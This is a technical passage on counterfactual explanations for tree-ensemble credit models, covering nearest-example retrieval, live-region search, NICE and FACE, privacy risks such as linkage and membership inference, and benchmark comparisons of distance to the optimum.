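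## Retrieving the nearest training example with the opposite prediction

A lender can avoid impossible combinations without writing a rule for each one by choosing the counterfactual from its own files. The problem is the same as before, except that x' must now be a stored example:

minimise d(x, x') subject to F(x') = y' and x' ∈ D,

where D is the training set. Because D is a finite list, the search needs no solver.

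### The procedure

The search takes five steps:

1. Run the deployed model on every stored example.
2. Keep the examples that the model assigns to the desired class.
3. Drop any that differ from x in a feature the person cannot change, such as sex, or that break another rule, such as the rule that age cannot fall.
4. Calculate the l1 distance from x to each remaining example.
5. Return the example with the smallest distance.

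The first two steps are the same for every rejected applicant, so the programmer repeats them only when the model or the data change. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada likewise sort their live regions in advance into one group per predicted class. If the model predicts a number, they sort the regions by that number and use a binary search to find the ones in the desired range. Both methods work equally well for single examples.

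Measuring the distances to 45,000 people with 12 attributes each takes 540,000 subtractions, which a laptop can do in well under a second. With millions of examples and few features, an index such as a KD-tree saves time, but with many features it can skip very few examples, and a plain scan is often just as fast. An index also doesn't account for which features a particular applicant cannot change, so the programmer can request the 100 nearest examples, apply the filters to those, and request more if none is left.

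The lender's applicant is 22, has been in the job for two years and earns 30. All four borrowers are older, so the rule that age cannot fall excludes none of them.

| Borrower | Age | Tenure | Income | l1 distance | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | +2 | +1 | +11 | 0.175 | reject |
| P2 | +4 | +1 | +34 | 0.445 | approve |
| P1 | +9 | +7 | +12 | 0.475 | approve |
| P3 | +23 | +13 | +40 | 1.185 | approve |

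The nearest training example with the opposite prediction is P2, which shows that the forest would have approved someone four years older, with one more year in the job and an income of 64 instead of 30.

### Why the filter uses predictions

A filter on recorded outcomes would return P4, who repaid the loan but whose profile all three trees reject. The lender could not detect the mistake from P4's distance of 0.175, because the minimum-norm counterfactual is at the same distance.

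Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, return the nearest training example whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction for the input. They point out that this example is always realistic. However, it isn't always a valid counterfactual, because the model's prediction for it may differ from its label.

How often the two filters differ depends on how closely the model fits the stored data. A forest of fully grown trees reproduces nearly all the labels it was trained on, so the filters rarely differ on its training set. They differ more often if the programmer limits the depth of the trees or adds examples from outside the training set. For instance, a model trained on the HELOC home-loan data in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was 72%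 accurate, so it disagreed with more than a quarter of the recorded outcomes.

The error rate among the returned examples is probably higher still. The search returns the borrowers who repaid and are most similar to a rejected applicant. Because a model tends to make the same prediction for similar people, these are the repaid borrowers it is most likely to have rejected too.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the forest approves a borrower who defaulted. The prediction filter keeps this borrower, and the explanation is still correct because it describes how the forest decides. But a lender may not want to present a defaulter as an example to follow. It can require both an approval and a repaid loan, as Laugel and colleagues do when they count only correctly classified examples as justification. If P2 had defaulted, this stricter filter would return P1, which is only slightly further away.

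The predictions must come from the deployed model, with the same cut-off for approval. Random forests also offer out-of-bag predictions, which leave out the trees trained on that example. These are useful for estimating accuracy, but the filter should not use them, because a new applicant with the same values would be scored using all the trees.

### What a real case guarantees

The returned example is valid because the programmer has run the model on that exact point and obtained the opposite prediction. Unlike a computed point just past a threshold, it needs no safety margin, as long as the letter to the applicant gives the values unrounded. Retraining the model may change its prediction for the example, which would then no longer be valid.

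Retrieving a training example also guarantees that its values occurred together at least once, provided the record is correct. The lender's search can't return a 22-year-old with nine years in the job unless such a person is in the files. Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, cites two comparisons in which methods that return real cases had the best plausibility scores.

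Records can be wrong, though. Suppose P2 earned 46 but a clerk typed 64. The forest approves P2 at 64 but would reject P2 at 46, because only Tree 2 would vote to approve. The applicant would then be comparing themselves with someone who never existed. A rule that excludes impossible combinations would not catch the error, since a 26-year-old can earn 64.

A real case may also be unusual. The search favours approved borrowers who resemble rejected ones, and these may not be typical of approved borrowers. A lender that has an outlier score can calculate it once for each stored example and exclude the highest-scoring ones. The lender can also look at the five nearest candidates instead of one. If four of them have long tenures and the nearest has a very high income, the nearest is probably not the most useful example for the applicant to follow.

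Using a real case also doesn't keep the list of changes short. The applicant can't tell from P2 alone that an income of 61 would have been enough without any other change.

Finally, the applicant may be unable to become like the person in the example. P2 is 26 and has a tenure of three years. The applicant will be 26 in four years, but if they stay in the same job, their tenure will by then be six years. To match P2 exactly, they would have to change jobs in a year's time and then more than double their income. The rule that tenure rises no faster than age does not exclude P2, because the applicant could change jobs.

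### Case-based reasoning and model inspection

Answering with a stored case predates the recent work on counterfactuals. In case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving similar past ones, the nearest case with a different outcome is called the nearest unlike neighbour. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, use this term and note that case-based systems normally explained a decision with the nearest *like* neighbour instead. For example, a refused applicant would hear that an earlier customer with the same salary had also been refused. The few researchers who had considered unlike neighbours for explanation used them mostly to indicate confidence in a prediction.

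Keane and Smyth illustrate the difference with an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. A man weighing 80 kg has had six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. In one stored case, a man who differed only in drinking over an hour and a half was under the limit. From this case, the user can learn that waiting might help. In another stored case, a woman who had 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal was also under the limit. Her case is also a real counterexample, but it differs in four ways, so it is hard to see which differences matter.

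Interactive tools for inspecting models later offered the same kind of search. In Google's What-If Tool, a user can select a case and look up the most similar one that the model predicts differently. Goethals lists it among the tools that return real cases, along with NICE in its basic setting. NICE's other settings edit the retrieved example. DiCE normally generates new points but can also return only training examples. Real cases are also useful to developers because they can open the full record and check whether the model or the data are at fault.

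### How rarely datasets hold a simple opposite case

Keane and Smyth called a counterfactual "good" if it differs from the source instance in at most two features. They based this limit on experiments in which people learned unfamiliar categories more easily when items differed in a single feature. They acknowledged that nobody had specifically tested the argument on explanations of AI models.

To find out how many good counterfactuals existing data contain, they took 20 datasets that are popular in case-based reasoning, with between 150 and 9,291 cases each. They compared every case with every case of a different class and counted the features that differed. In 17 datasets, the share of pairs with at most two differences rounded to 0.0%. It was 0.3% for the iris data and for a dataset of votes in the US Congress, and 1.5% for the blood alcohol data. In both credit datasets, which have 15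 and 20 features, about 99.9% of pairs differed in at least five.

These figures overstate the shortage of good counterfactuals, because each case needs only one. The blood alcohol data have 19 million pairs, of which 1.5% is 285,000. Each pair involves two cases, so each of the 9,291 cases has about 61 good counterfactuals on average, though some may have none. Even 0.05% of the 177,000 pairs in the German Credit data would be 88 pairs.

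The comparison also treated values as different unless they matched exactly, even incomes of 30,000 and 30,001. Keane and Smyth therefore repeated part of the work with a tolerance of a few per cent, this time counting cases instead of pairs. Just over 20% of cases in the abalone data then had a good counterfactual, compared with 4% in the liver data and 6% in a wine dataset with 6,400 cases. The average across the five datasets they studied more closely was about 11%.

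The 11% figure is more useful to a lender because it suggests that about nine in ten applicants would receive an explanation with three or more changes, at least with files and features like these. Results should improve with larger files. But each added feature is another way for two people to differ, and credit files tend to have many features. Keane and Smyth responded by building new cases from the good pairs they had found.

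A tolerance can hide a change that matters. If the lender ignored differences of up to 2.5% of each feature's span, it would ignore P2's extra year of tenure and count only two differences from the applicant. This is harmless here, because the forest also approves someone with P2's age and income and the applicant's tenure of 2. But the difference between a tenure of 6 and one of 7 is just as small, and it changes Tree 3's vote for anyone earning 60 or less. Before leaving a small difference out of the letter, the lender should set that feature to the applicant's value and run the forest again.

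### Thin data and rare classes

The nearest example can only be close if the files contain enough approved borrowers of roughly the right kind. When n examples are spread evenly over D independent features, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to

n^(−1/D).

The lender needs eight times as many approved borrowers to halve this distance when there are three features, and 2^10 = 1,024 times as many when there are ten. These multiples are usually smaller in practice because real features are correlated and the data are clumped, but collecting more data is still a slow way to get closer examples.

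The same formula gives the effect of a rare target class. If the model approves 1% of the stored cases instead of half, there are 50 times fewer candidates, and the typical distance grows by a factor of 3.7 with three features or 1.5 with ten. With many features, the factor is smaller but the nearest examples are already far away.

Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the type of explanation for each input by estimating two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from having too few similar training cases, and the other from classes that overlap even where data are plentiful. Where the classes overlapped more, the nearest example of the other class tended to be closer, so they recommend counterfactuals for those inputs. For inputs deep inside one class, they recommend scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. If the training data contain too few similar cases, they withhold the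 explanation.

Withholding any explanation seems too strict for a lender that still acts on the prediction. If the model has too little information about an applicant to explain the decision, that is also a reason to pass the application to a person.

### When no candidate is left

Filters can quickly exclude most of a large dataset. Suppose a lender has 10,000 approved borrowers and considers only those who share the applicant's sex, region (one of ten) and marital status (one of four). If the groups within each category are equally large and the categories are independent, 125 borrowers match the applicant. If the lender also requires the same nationality and number of children, an applicant from a small group may have no match.

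The simplest remedy is to search a larger pool. The filter uses predictions, so a stored case needs no recorded outcome. The lender can add recent applications whose loans are still running, or applications that were refused under an older model but would be approved under the current one. These cases give the same guarantees as training examples. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada likewise use validation and test data as well as training data to decide which regions are live.

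The lender can also check whether every filter is necessary. If the applicant agrees, it can drop a filter based on a preference, such as not wanting to move to another region, but not one based on a fact such as place of birth. Dropping the filter on a fixed feature can be a mistake even if none of the trees tests that feature, because the borrower's other values may depend on it. P2's income, for example, may be common at 26 and very rare at 22.

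An applicant may still have a way to get approved when the list of candidates is empty. With an income limit of 36, the lender's applicant has no candidates but would still be approved after seven more years in the job. A constrained search over all regions would find this change, so the lender should run one before telling any applicant that nothing would have helped.

The search can also fail by returning someone very distant, because it returns the nearest candidate however far away that candidate is. Without P1 and P2, it would return P3, a 45-year-old with 15 years in the job and an income of 70. The lender can prevent this by setting a maximum distance and treating the list as empty if no candidate is within it.

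### When the answer is someone's record

A nearest-example counterfactual can reveal a borrower's private data. The letter to the applicant lists only differences, but the applicant can add them to their own values. Adding four years of age, one year in the job and 34,000 in salary gives P2's exact record of age 26, three years in the job and a salary of 64,000. If a 26-year-old colleague joined three years ago and borrowed from the same lender, the applicant may now know that colleague's salary.

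Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack. In their example, Lisa is 21, lives in Brussels, earns $50,000 and is single. The bank rejects her and explains that she would have received credit if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman in the bank's data who lives in Antwerp. If Lisa can identify her, for instance from a voter list, she learns that Fiona earns $60,000.

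She also learns that Fiona is single, because the explanation doesn't mention relationship status, which means Fiona's is the same as Lisa's. Leaving out unchanged features shortens an explanation, but someone who knows the method can still infer them.

The attacker must know from other sources who is in the data, along with attributes such as age, sex and city, which together can identify a person even without a name. Goethals cites an estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. An attacker who can submit invented profiles does not have to be a real applicant, and can choose profiles close to that of the person they are curious about.

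In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can collect in this way. They set DiCE to return only training examples and used it to explain decision trees, random forests and neural networks trained on heart disease and census data. In one attack, the outsider submits profiles and keeps the answers. This recovered real records in every set-up. A single query can be enough, because every answer is a training example.

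The experiment did not recover all the training records, because some were too far from the other class to be anyone's nearest example. The privacy risk therefore falls mainly on people near the decision boundary. The experiment probably overstates how many records an outsider would recover, since Müssener and colleagues submitted the training records themselves as queries, whereas an outsider would have to guess suitable profiles.

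Their other attack, called membership inference, tests whether a known person is in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data was a patient at a heart clinic. The attacker requests a counterfactual for the person, then a counterfactual for that answer, and checks whether the second answer is the original person. In the lender's data, P2's nearest rejected case is P4, and P4's nearest approved case is P2, so the attacker knows that P2 is in the training data. For P1, the first answer is also P4, but the second is P2, so the attacker fails to detect P1.

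This attack was right in more than 60% of cases in every set-up, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker can be more certain about some people than this accuracy suggests. Müssener and colleagues had removed duplicate records, so nobody outside the training data could be returned as a counterfactual, and every error was a member the attack missed, like P1. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an accuracy of 60% therefore means that the attacker correctly identified one member in five, with no false alarms.

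### Whether computed points are safer

A computed counterfactual doesn't normally copy anyone's record, but it can still reveal something about the training data. Babaei and colleagues studied an attacker who has a collection of released counterfactuals and some similar public data, but no access to the model. The attacker combines several statistical tests of whether a person's record lies unusually close to the released points. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

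| Dataset | Counterfactuals from the training data | Computed with Wachter and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.624 | 0.694 |
| HELOC | 0.534 | 0.495 |
| Adult | 0.509 | 0.513 |
| ACS income | 0.510 | 0.513 |

Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable, but these averages support that only for HELOC. On COMPAS the computed points leaked more, and on the two largest datasets neither kind leaked much. The attacker's most confident guesses support the conclusion better. When the attack misclassified 1% of non-members as members, it correctly identified 4.7% of members from real HELOC examples and 0.9% from computed points. By this measure, real examples also leaked more on Adult and ACS income, but not on COMPAS.

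The test also understates the privacy risk of using real examples. Its attacker does not know how the counterfactuals were produced and treats them as synthetic data. An attacker who knew that they were training records could look for the person among them without any statistical analysis.

Babaei and colleagues also counted how many training records matched each returned example exactly. The average was about 3.5 for COMPAS, 1.2 for Adult and 1.0 for ACS income. A COMPAS record therefore often describes several people, which makes it harder to link to any one of them, while an ACS record usually describes just one.

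In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) found similarly uneven results for attacks that use only the distance between a person and their counterfactual. In the study that introduced this attack, the AUC was 0.679 for one method on the HELOC data but close to guessing in several tests on other datasets. Computed points therefore carry some risk, which the lender can measure only by testing its own model. Returning a real example always discloses someone's record, and the remaining risk is that someone could identify the person.

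### Hiding one borrower among several

Goethals and colleagues propose making the explanation k-anonymous. The lender widens the identifying values until they fit at least k people in the training data. Lisa's explanation could give an age of 24 to 26 instead of 24, which fits both Fiona and another woman in Antwerp, Ingrid. Lisa then can't tell whose income she has learned. In this small dataset that protects neither woman well, because both are single and earn $60,000, so Lisa would be right about either of them.

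Widening can also make the explanation wrong. Ingrid is 26 and matches Fiona in everything but age, yet the bank's model rejects her, so the explanation "aged 24 to 26" covers someone who would not receive credit. Goethals and colleagues introduced a measure called pureness to assess the validity of such explanations. They found that anonymising only the explanations gave better explanations than anonymising the whole dataset first. Goethals adds that stronger privacy requirements lower the quality of explanations, especially for minority groups, whose members have fewer similar people to be grouped with.

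*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a less favourable result. Its test started with 100 counterfactuals per person and required each published one to share its identifying values with at least one other. This usually protected sensitive attributes better but left far fewer valid counterfactuals. The two findings are compatible because one compares anonymous explanations with an anonymous dataset and the other compares them with unprotected explanations. The paper's own method instead generalises values into broader groups from the start.

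With a tree ensemble, the lender can check every point in a widened explanation, using the same test that budgeted counterfactual maps apply to a box. Suppose the lender replaces P2's record with an age of 20 to 30, a tenure of up to five years and an income of 61 to 70. Trees 2 and 3 predict approval everywhere in this box, so every profile in it is valid. If at least k of the lender's borrowers fall in the box, the lender can publish the ranges instead of P2's values. The ranges are also more useful to the applicant, who no longer has to wonder why the income is 64. However, they may include combinations that no real borrower had, which weakens the guarantee that made the real example attractive.

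### What outsiders can learn about the model

Computed counterfactuals put the lender's model at greater risk of being copied. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed that an outsider who can request exact closest counterfactuals can build a copy of a tree ensemble that returns the same class as the original for every input, though its structure may differ. Each counterfactual lies at a point where the prediction changes, so it reveals the position of a split. The outsider divides feature space there and requests counterfactuals within each part, repeating this until the prediction is constant in every part.

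For the lender's applicant, the minimum-norm answer of nine years in the job shows that the forest's decision changes between eight and nine years, while P2's record shows only that the forest approves one particular profile. The exact attack also assumes that the outsider can restrict each search to a chosen part of feature space, which a lender's website may not allow.

Real training examples still help someone build an approximate copy of the model, because each one comes with the model's prediction. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that trained a copy on inputs and their counterfactuals, without needing exact boundary points. After 1,000 queries on the Adult data, the copy agreed with the original in about 93% of cases. The original models were a logistic regression and a neural network, so the figure may not apply to forests.

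Limiting the number of queries protects the model better than the borrowers, because copying a large forest takes many answers but a single answer is enough to disclose a borrower's record. A lender that sends real examples to applicants therefore has to anonymise every example, including the first. A developer who is already allowed to see the training data can look at the original record.

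## Methods between the two, and the measured gap in distance

The minimum-norm search considers every point that the forest approves, while the nearest-example search considers only the approved borrowers in the files. Live regions, which contain at least one data point, offer a set of candidates in between. Every approved borrower lies in a live approval region, and every live approval region is an approval region, so each set of candidates contains the next. The minimum over a larger set can't exceed the minimum over a smaller one, so

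d(all approval regions) ≤ d(live approval regions) ≤ d(approved borrowers),

where d(S) is the distance from the applicant to the nearest point of S. The lender's files give this result with and without P1:

| Candidates | Nearest with P1 in the files | Nearest without P1 |
|---|---|---|
| all approval regions | (22, 9, 30) at 0.175 | (22, 9, 30) at 0.175 |
| live approval regions | (22, 9, 30) at 0.175 | (22, 2, 61) at 0.31 |
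| approved borrowers | P2 at 0.445 | P2 at 0.445 |

P1 is the only borrower with a tenure above 8 and an income up to 45. Without P1, that region is no longer live, and all three distances differ.

The ordering holds only if all three searches use the same distance and constraints. If only the search over all regions has a plausibility constraint, the point it finds may be farther away than the nearest training example.

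### Searching only the live regions

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method, LIRE (short for live-region search), prepares its boxes once for each forest and then searches them for each applicant:

1. Run every stored example through the forest and record the leaf it reaches in each tree.
2. Intersect the boxes of those leaves. For each feature, this means taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.
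3. Store the resulting box with the forest's prediction, and drop duplicates.
4. For a new applicant, calculate the distance to every stored box with the desired class.
5. Return the point in the nearest box that is closest to the applicant.

P1, for example, reaches leaves that require a tenure above 8 in Tree 1, an income up to 45 in Tree 2 and a tenure above 6.5 in Tree 3. The intersection of these leaves' regions covers tenure above 8, income up to 45 and any age.

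There can't be more boxes than examples, so the search is fast. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada report that scanning a million boxes with 100 features takes less than a second on a laptop.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada argue that the answers also tend to be realistic, because the live regions serve as a rough estimate of the data's density, constant inside each live region and zero everywhere else. In the lender's case, however, P1's box is live but has no limits on age, so the nearest point in it is again the impossible (22, 9, 30).

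In a real forest the boxes are much narrower. With 100 fully grown trees, a point must reach the same leaf as P1 in all 100 to be in P1's box. If many of those trees test age on the path to that leaf, only ages close to 31 stay in the box. The answer is more realistic, but it moves away from the applicant and towards P1. The re-test by Khouna and colleagues fits this explanation. On the diabetes data, LIRE's answers went from 2.5 to 2.8 times the optimal distance as the forest grew from 100 trees of depth 8 to 1,000 trees of depth 10.

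*Efficient and Effective Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forests* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) introduced EECE, which combines Feature Tweaking with live regions. On the same forests, its answers improved from 1.10 to 1.05 times the optimum. However, EECE took 1.5 seconds per query on the largest forest, compared with 2 milliseconds for LIRE.

The nearest live box does not always contain the nearest example. In the lender's case, the nearest box is P1's, but the nearest approved borrower is P2. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada show the same effect on handwritten digits. To turn one image of a 1 into an 8, LIRE found a point at an l2 distance of 2.8. The training image in the same box was 8.6 away, while another training image of an 8 was 5.3 away. A lender that wants to show a real borrower alongside a computed answer therefore has to choose between the borrower in the same box as that answer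 and the one most similar to the applicant.

In another of their examples, a search over all regions changed a 1 into a 4 at a distance of 3.06, but the forest gave the result only a 28% probability of being a 4. LIRE's result was slightly farther away, at 3.32, but it had a probability of 77% and included the horizontal stroke of a 4. They picked this single example to make the point, but it shows why the closest valid point can be a poor explanation even when every pixel has an allowed value.

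LIRE also works for oblique trees, which compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. Such a tree could separate possible from impossible combinations of age and tenure with a single sloping split, although training would choose that split only if it helped to predict repayment. The regions are no longer boxes, so the search must solve a small optimisation problem for each one. With 30 oblique trees, the search took 152 seconds per query on the digit images.

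### How much farther away the nearest example is

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared LIRE with the nearest example and with OCEAN, the exact mixed-integer method. They used random forests with fully grown trees and ten source instances per dataset. The table gives average l1 distances, scaled so that LIRE's distance is 1. The forests had 100 trees except in the last row. They recorded a timeout for the whole dataset if OCEAN took more than 500 seconds on any source instance.

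| Dataset | Features | Exact optimum | Nearest example | Nearest example relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 2.8 times |
| Climate | 18 | 0.38 | 2.67 | 7.0 times |
| Spambase | 57 | timeout | 1.15 | at least 3.1 times |
| Yeast | 8 | timeout | 1.33 | at least 1.3 times |
| Letter | 16 | timeout | 1.96 | at least 2.0 times |
| MNIST digits | 784 | timeout | 1.88 | at least 1.9 times |
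| MiniBooNE | 50 | timeout | 1.42 | at least 1.4 times |
| Swarm | 2,400 | timeout | 27.00 | at least 27 times |
| Swarm, 1,000 trees | 2,400 | timeout | 18.59 | at least 19 times |

The lower limits hold because the optimum can't be farther away than LIRE's answer. For Spambase, Feature Tweaking, the heuristic that works through the trees one at a time, gives a tighter limit. It found valid points at an average distance of 0.37, so the optimum is at most that far away on average. Under l2, OCEAN did finish on Spambase, and the nearest example was 12 times as far away as the optimum.

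The gap is therefore large even on small datasets, but these figures are rough. For breast cancer, the nearest example's distance of 1.25 has a standard deviation of 0.56 across the ten source instances. The ordering guarantees the direction of the gap, but another ten patients could easily give a different ratio.

The gap depends on the number of trees as well as the number of features. On the Swarm data, the gap between LIRE and the nearest example was smaller with 1,000 trees than with 100. It also shrank on a dataset of CT scans with 384 features, where the forest predicts a number and the counterfactual has to bring it into a chosen interval. The nearest example there was 3.42 times as far away as LIRE's answer with 100 trees and 2.24 times as far with 1,000. Adding trees hardly changes how far away the examples are, so the gap probably narrowed because the boxes shrank and LIRE's answers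 moved closer to the examples.

Forests with few leaves show the opposite effect. In an aircraft control dataset, the trees had only 18 leaves on average, and the 7,154 examples fell into 1,106 live regions. The nearest example was 4.58 times as far away as LIRE's answer, although the dataset has just 40 features.

OCEAN timed out so often because the trees were deep. Their average depth was between 24 and 35 on the datasets with timeouts, while Parmentier and Vidal had mostly tested OCEAN on trees of depth 5. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada consider those tests too optimistic, since limiting tree depth can make a random forest less accurate. Their criticism applies less to boosted models, which normally use shallow trees. Exact methods have improved since 2023. Budgeted counterfactual maps have proved answers optimal for forests of 1,000 trees of depth 10, so a new experiment could probably find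 some of the missing optima, at least for datasets with few features.

They also found that OCEAN sometimes stopped with an error when a source instance had a value outside the range of the training data. A lender could hit this error with an applicant older than anyone in the training data, so it should test such cases before relying on a solver.

### Where the extra distance comes from

In the lender's case, one can trace the whole gap between P2 and the optimum:

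| Part of P2's distance | Amount |
|---|---|
| distance to the closest valid point, (22, 9, 30) | 0.175 |
| extra distance to P2's region, whose closest point is (22, 2, 61) | 0.135 |
| four years of age and one year of tenure that the forest does not require | 0.105 |
| an income of 64 where 61 would be enough | 0.030 |
| total | 0.445 |

Half of the 0.27 gap comes from moving to a different region, and the other half comes from changes within that region that don't affect the prediction. A search over live regions removes the second half, and also the first if the nearest approval region is live.

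The optimum in this table describes a person who cannot exist. If tenure can rise no faster than age, the closest valid point is (22, 2, 61), at a distance of 0.31, and P2 is 1.4 times as far away as that point, instead of 2.5 times as far as the original optimum. The published gaps probably also overstate the distance added by using real examples, because the exact optimum in Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's problem does not have to be plausible. Parmentier and Vidal's isolation-forest constraint alone raised the mean distance on the COMPAS data nearly fivefold, an increase of the same order as the gaps above. To measure the distance that real examples add, a lender would need to compare them with the closest point that satisfies its own rules.

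### Copying a neighbour's values one at a time

Another way to shorten the distance is to start from the nearest example and keep only the differences that matter. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, do this as follows:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model assigns to the other class and classifies correctly.
2. List the features in which this neighbour differs from the source instance.
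3. For each listed feature, make a copy of the source instance with only that value taken from the neighbour.
4. Keep the copy with the highest reward. If the model assigns it to the other class, return it. Otherwise, repeat step 3 from this copy with the remaining features.

The search always succeeds, because copying every feature produces the neighbour. With m differing features, it evaluates at most m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2 copies, or 120 for 15 features. It doesn't need access to the trees' structure.

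For the lender's applicant, the neighbour is P2. Copying P2's age or tenure gains no votes, but copying P2's income gains the votes of Trees 2 and 3. The result is (22, 2, 64), which changes one feature and is at a distance of 0.34 from the applicant. The income of 64 is still higher than necessary, and because it is P2's actual income, the letter would disclose that figure but not P2's age or tenure.

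Combining values from two real people may produce an impossible person. If the neighbour is P1, copying P1's tenure of 9 is enough for approval, and the answer is again (22, 9, 30). This would happen with NICE's standard distance, which makes P1 slightly nearer than P2 when computed with the feature ranges of P1 to P4. The paper *counterfactuals* (2023), on the R package of that name, describes this distance as Gower distance without the averaging.

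The programmer could reject copies that break a rule. Under the rule that tenure rises no faster than age, NICE would have to copy P1's age first and then its tenure, which gives (31, 9, 30) at a distance of 0.355. But copying only the age or only P1's income of 42 gains no votes, so the two tie in the first round. If NICE chose the income first, it would end up copying all three values and returning P1. Such ties are more likely for forests than for smooth models, because a small change often leaves every tree's output the same.

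NICE has three rewards for choosing between copies:

- The sparsity reward is the improvement in the model's score, which favours the most effective single changes.
- The proximity reward is the improvement in the score divided by the added distance.
- The plausibility reward multiplies the improvement in the score by the reduction in an autoencoder's error. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an example and reconstructs it, and it tends to make larger errors on unusual examples.

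NICE's plausibility reward is the product of two factors. If a copy lowers the score and increases the autoencoder's error, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so NICE can reward a change that is worse in both respects.

Brughmans and colleagues give an example from the Adult census data, for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. A 52-year-old woman who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains gets a negative prediction. Her nearest neighbour in the other class is 54, works 50 hours and has capital gains of $5,178. With the sparsity or proximity reward, NICE changes only the capital gains. With the plausibility reward, it also raises her age to 54, which fits the data better but is not something she can control.

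A NICE answer is never farther from the original point than the neighbour it uses, because each feature has either its original value or the neighbour's. Either NICE or LIRE can give the closer answer. NICE can return a point in an empty region that is closer than any live region, but LIRE moves each feature only as far as the edge of the box, whereas NICE moves a changed feature all the way to the neighbour's value.

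### How NICE compares with other methods

Brughmans and colleagues tested NICE on 40 datasets. For each dataset, they explained 200 predictions from a random forest and 200 from a neural network. They ranked ten methods on every prediction, with 1 as the best, and gave a method the worst rank if it found no counterfactual. The table shows seven of the methods for random forests. SEDC, a tabular version of Martens and Provost's method, changes features to their average or most common value instead of a neighbour's value.

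| Method | Predictions explained | Mean time (seconds) | Sparsity rank | Distance rank | Plausibility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | 100% | 0.06 | 4.73 | 4.56 | 2.91 |
| NICE, sparsity | 100% | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.63 | 4.10 |
| NICE, proximity | 100% | 0.93 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 4.13 |
| NICE, plausibility | 100% | 2.09 | 3.15 | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 48% | 0.32 | 5.10 | 5.85 | 6.67 |
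| SEDC | 72% | 1.50 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| DiCE | 63% | 2,017 | 4.11 | 5.50 | 6.43 |

Copying only some of the neighbour's values shortens the distance and the list of changes, but makes the result less plausible. The plausibility ranks in the table use the autoencoder's error, which favours the version of NICE that optimises it. When Brughmans and colleagues instead measured the average distance to the five nearest training examples, the unedited neighbour ranked 1.77, against 2.54 for that version and about 3.9 for the other two. The unedited neighbour was also significantly better on two further measures of plausibility.

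The choice of distance hardly affected how the methods compared. For random forests, their ranks under different versions of l1 and l2 correlated at 0.94 or higher. The choice of plausibility measure mattered more, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.75. Scaling made a small difference between two nearest-example methods. NICE's unedited neighbour ranked better with range scaling and the What-If Tool's ranked better with standard deviations, because each tool had used that scaling in its own search.

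DiCE's mean time of more than half an hour is weak evidence of its speed in general, because Khouna and colleagues needed only one to two seconds per query with another set-up. The table compares distances by rank, so it does not show how much shorter NICE's distances are. It also does not include an exact search. Brughmans and colleagues left out MACE, the solver-based method, because it was slow and encoded categories in a way that did not fit their models.

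Newer benchmarks do not seem to measure the gap in distance directly. Khouna and colleagues' comparison includes exact methods and LIRE but no search for the nearest example. *CEL* (2026) covers 14 methods on 18 datasets and finds that none is best on every measure. It reports that Wachter and colleagues' method and CADEX produce closer counterfactuals that may lie where data are sparse, which agrees with the results for NICE, but its conclusions mention no exact solver for tree ensembles. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's 2023 results, with ten source instances per dataset, therefore still appear to be the most direct measurement of the gap.

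### Paths through dense data

LIRE and NICE try to bring a real example closer. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, are willing to return a more distant one if people like the applicant could get there gradually. They give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. FACE works in four steps:

1. Treat every training example as a node, and connect two examples if they are at most a distance ε apart and the change from one to the other is allowed.
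2. Give each connection a cost that increases with its length and decreases with the density of the data at its midpoint.
3. Select the examples that the model assigns to the desired class with enough confidence and that lie where the data are dense enough.
4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, to find the cheapest path from the source instance to one of them.

The cost of a connection between examples x_i and x_j is

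w_ij = f(p((x_i + x_j)/2)) · ‖x_i − x_j‖,

where p is the estimated density and f is a decreasing function, such as the negative logarithm. A connection of length 0.2 then costs 0.14 if the density at its midpoint is 0.5, and 0.92 if the density is 0.01. Six short steps through the dense area would cost less than one step of the same length through the sparse one.

A programmer should follow the description rather than the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode omits a connection only if the two examples are too far apart *and* the change is allowed, but it should omit the connection if they are too far apart *or* the change is not allowed.

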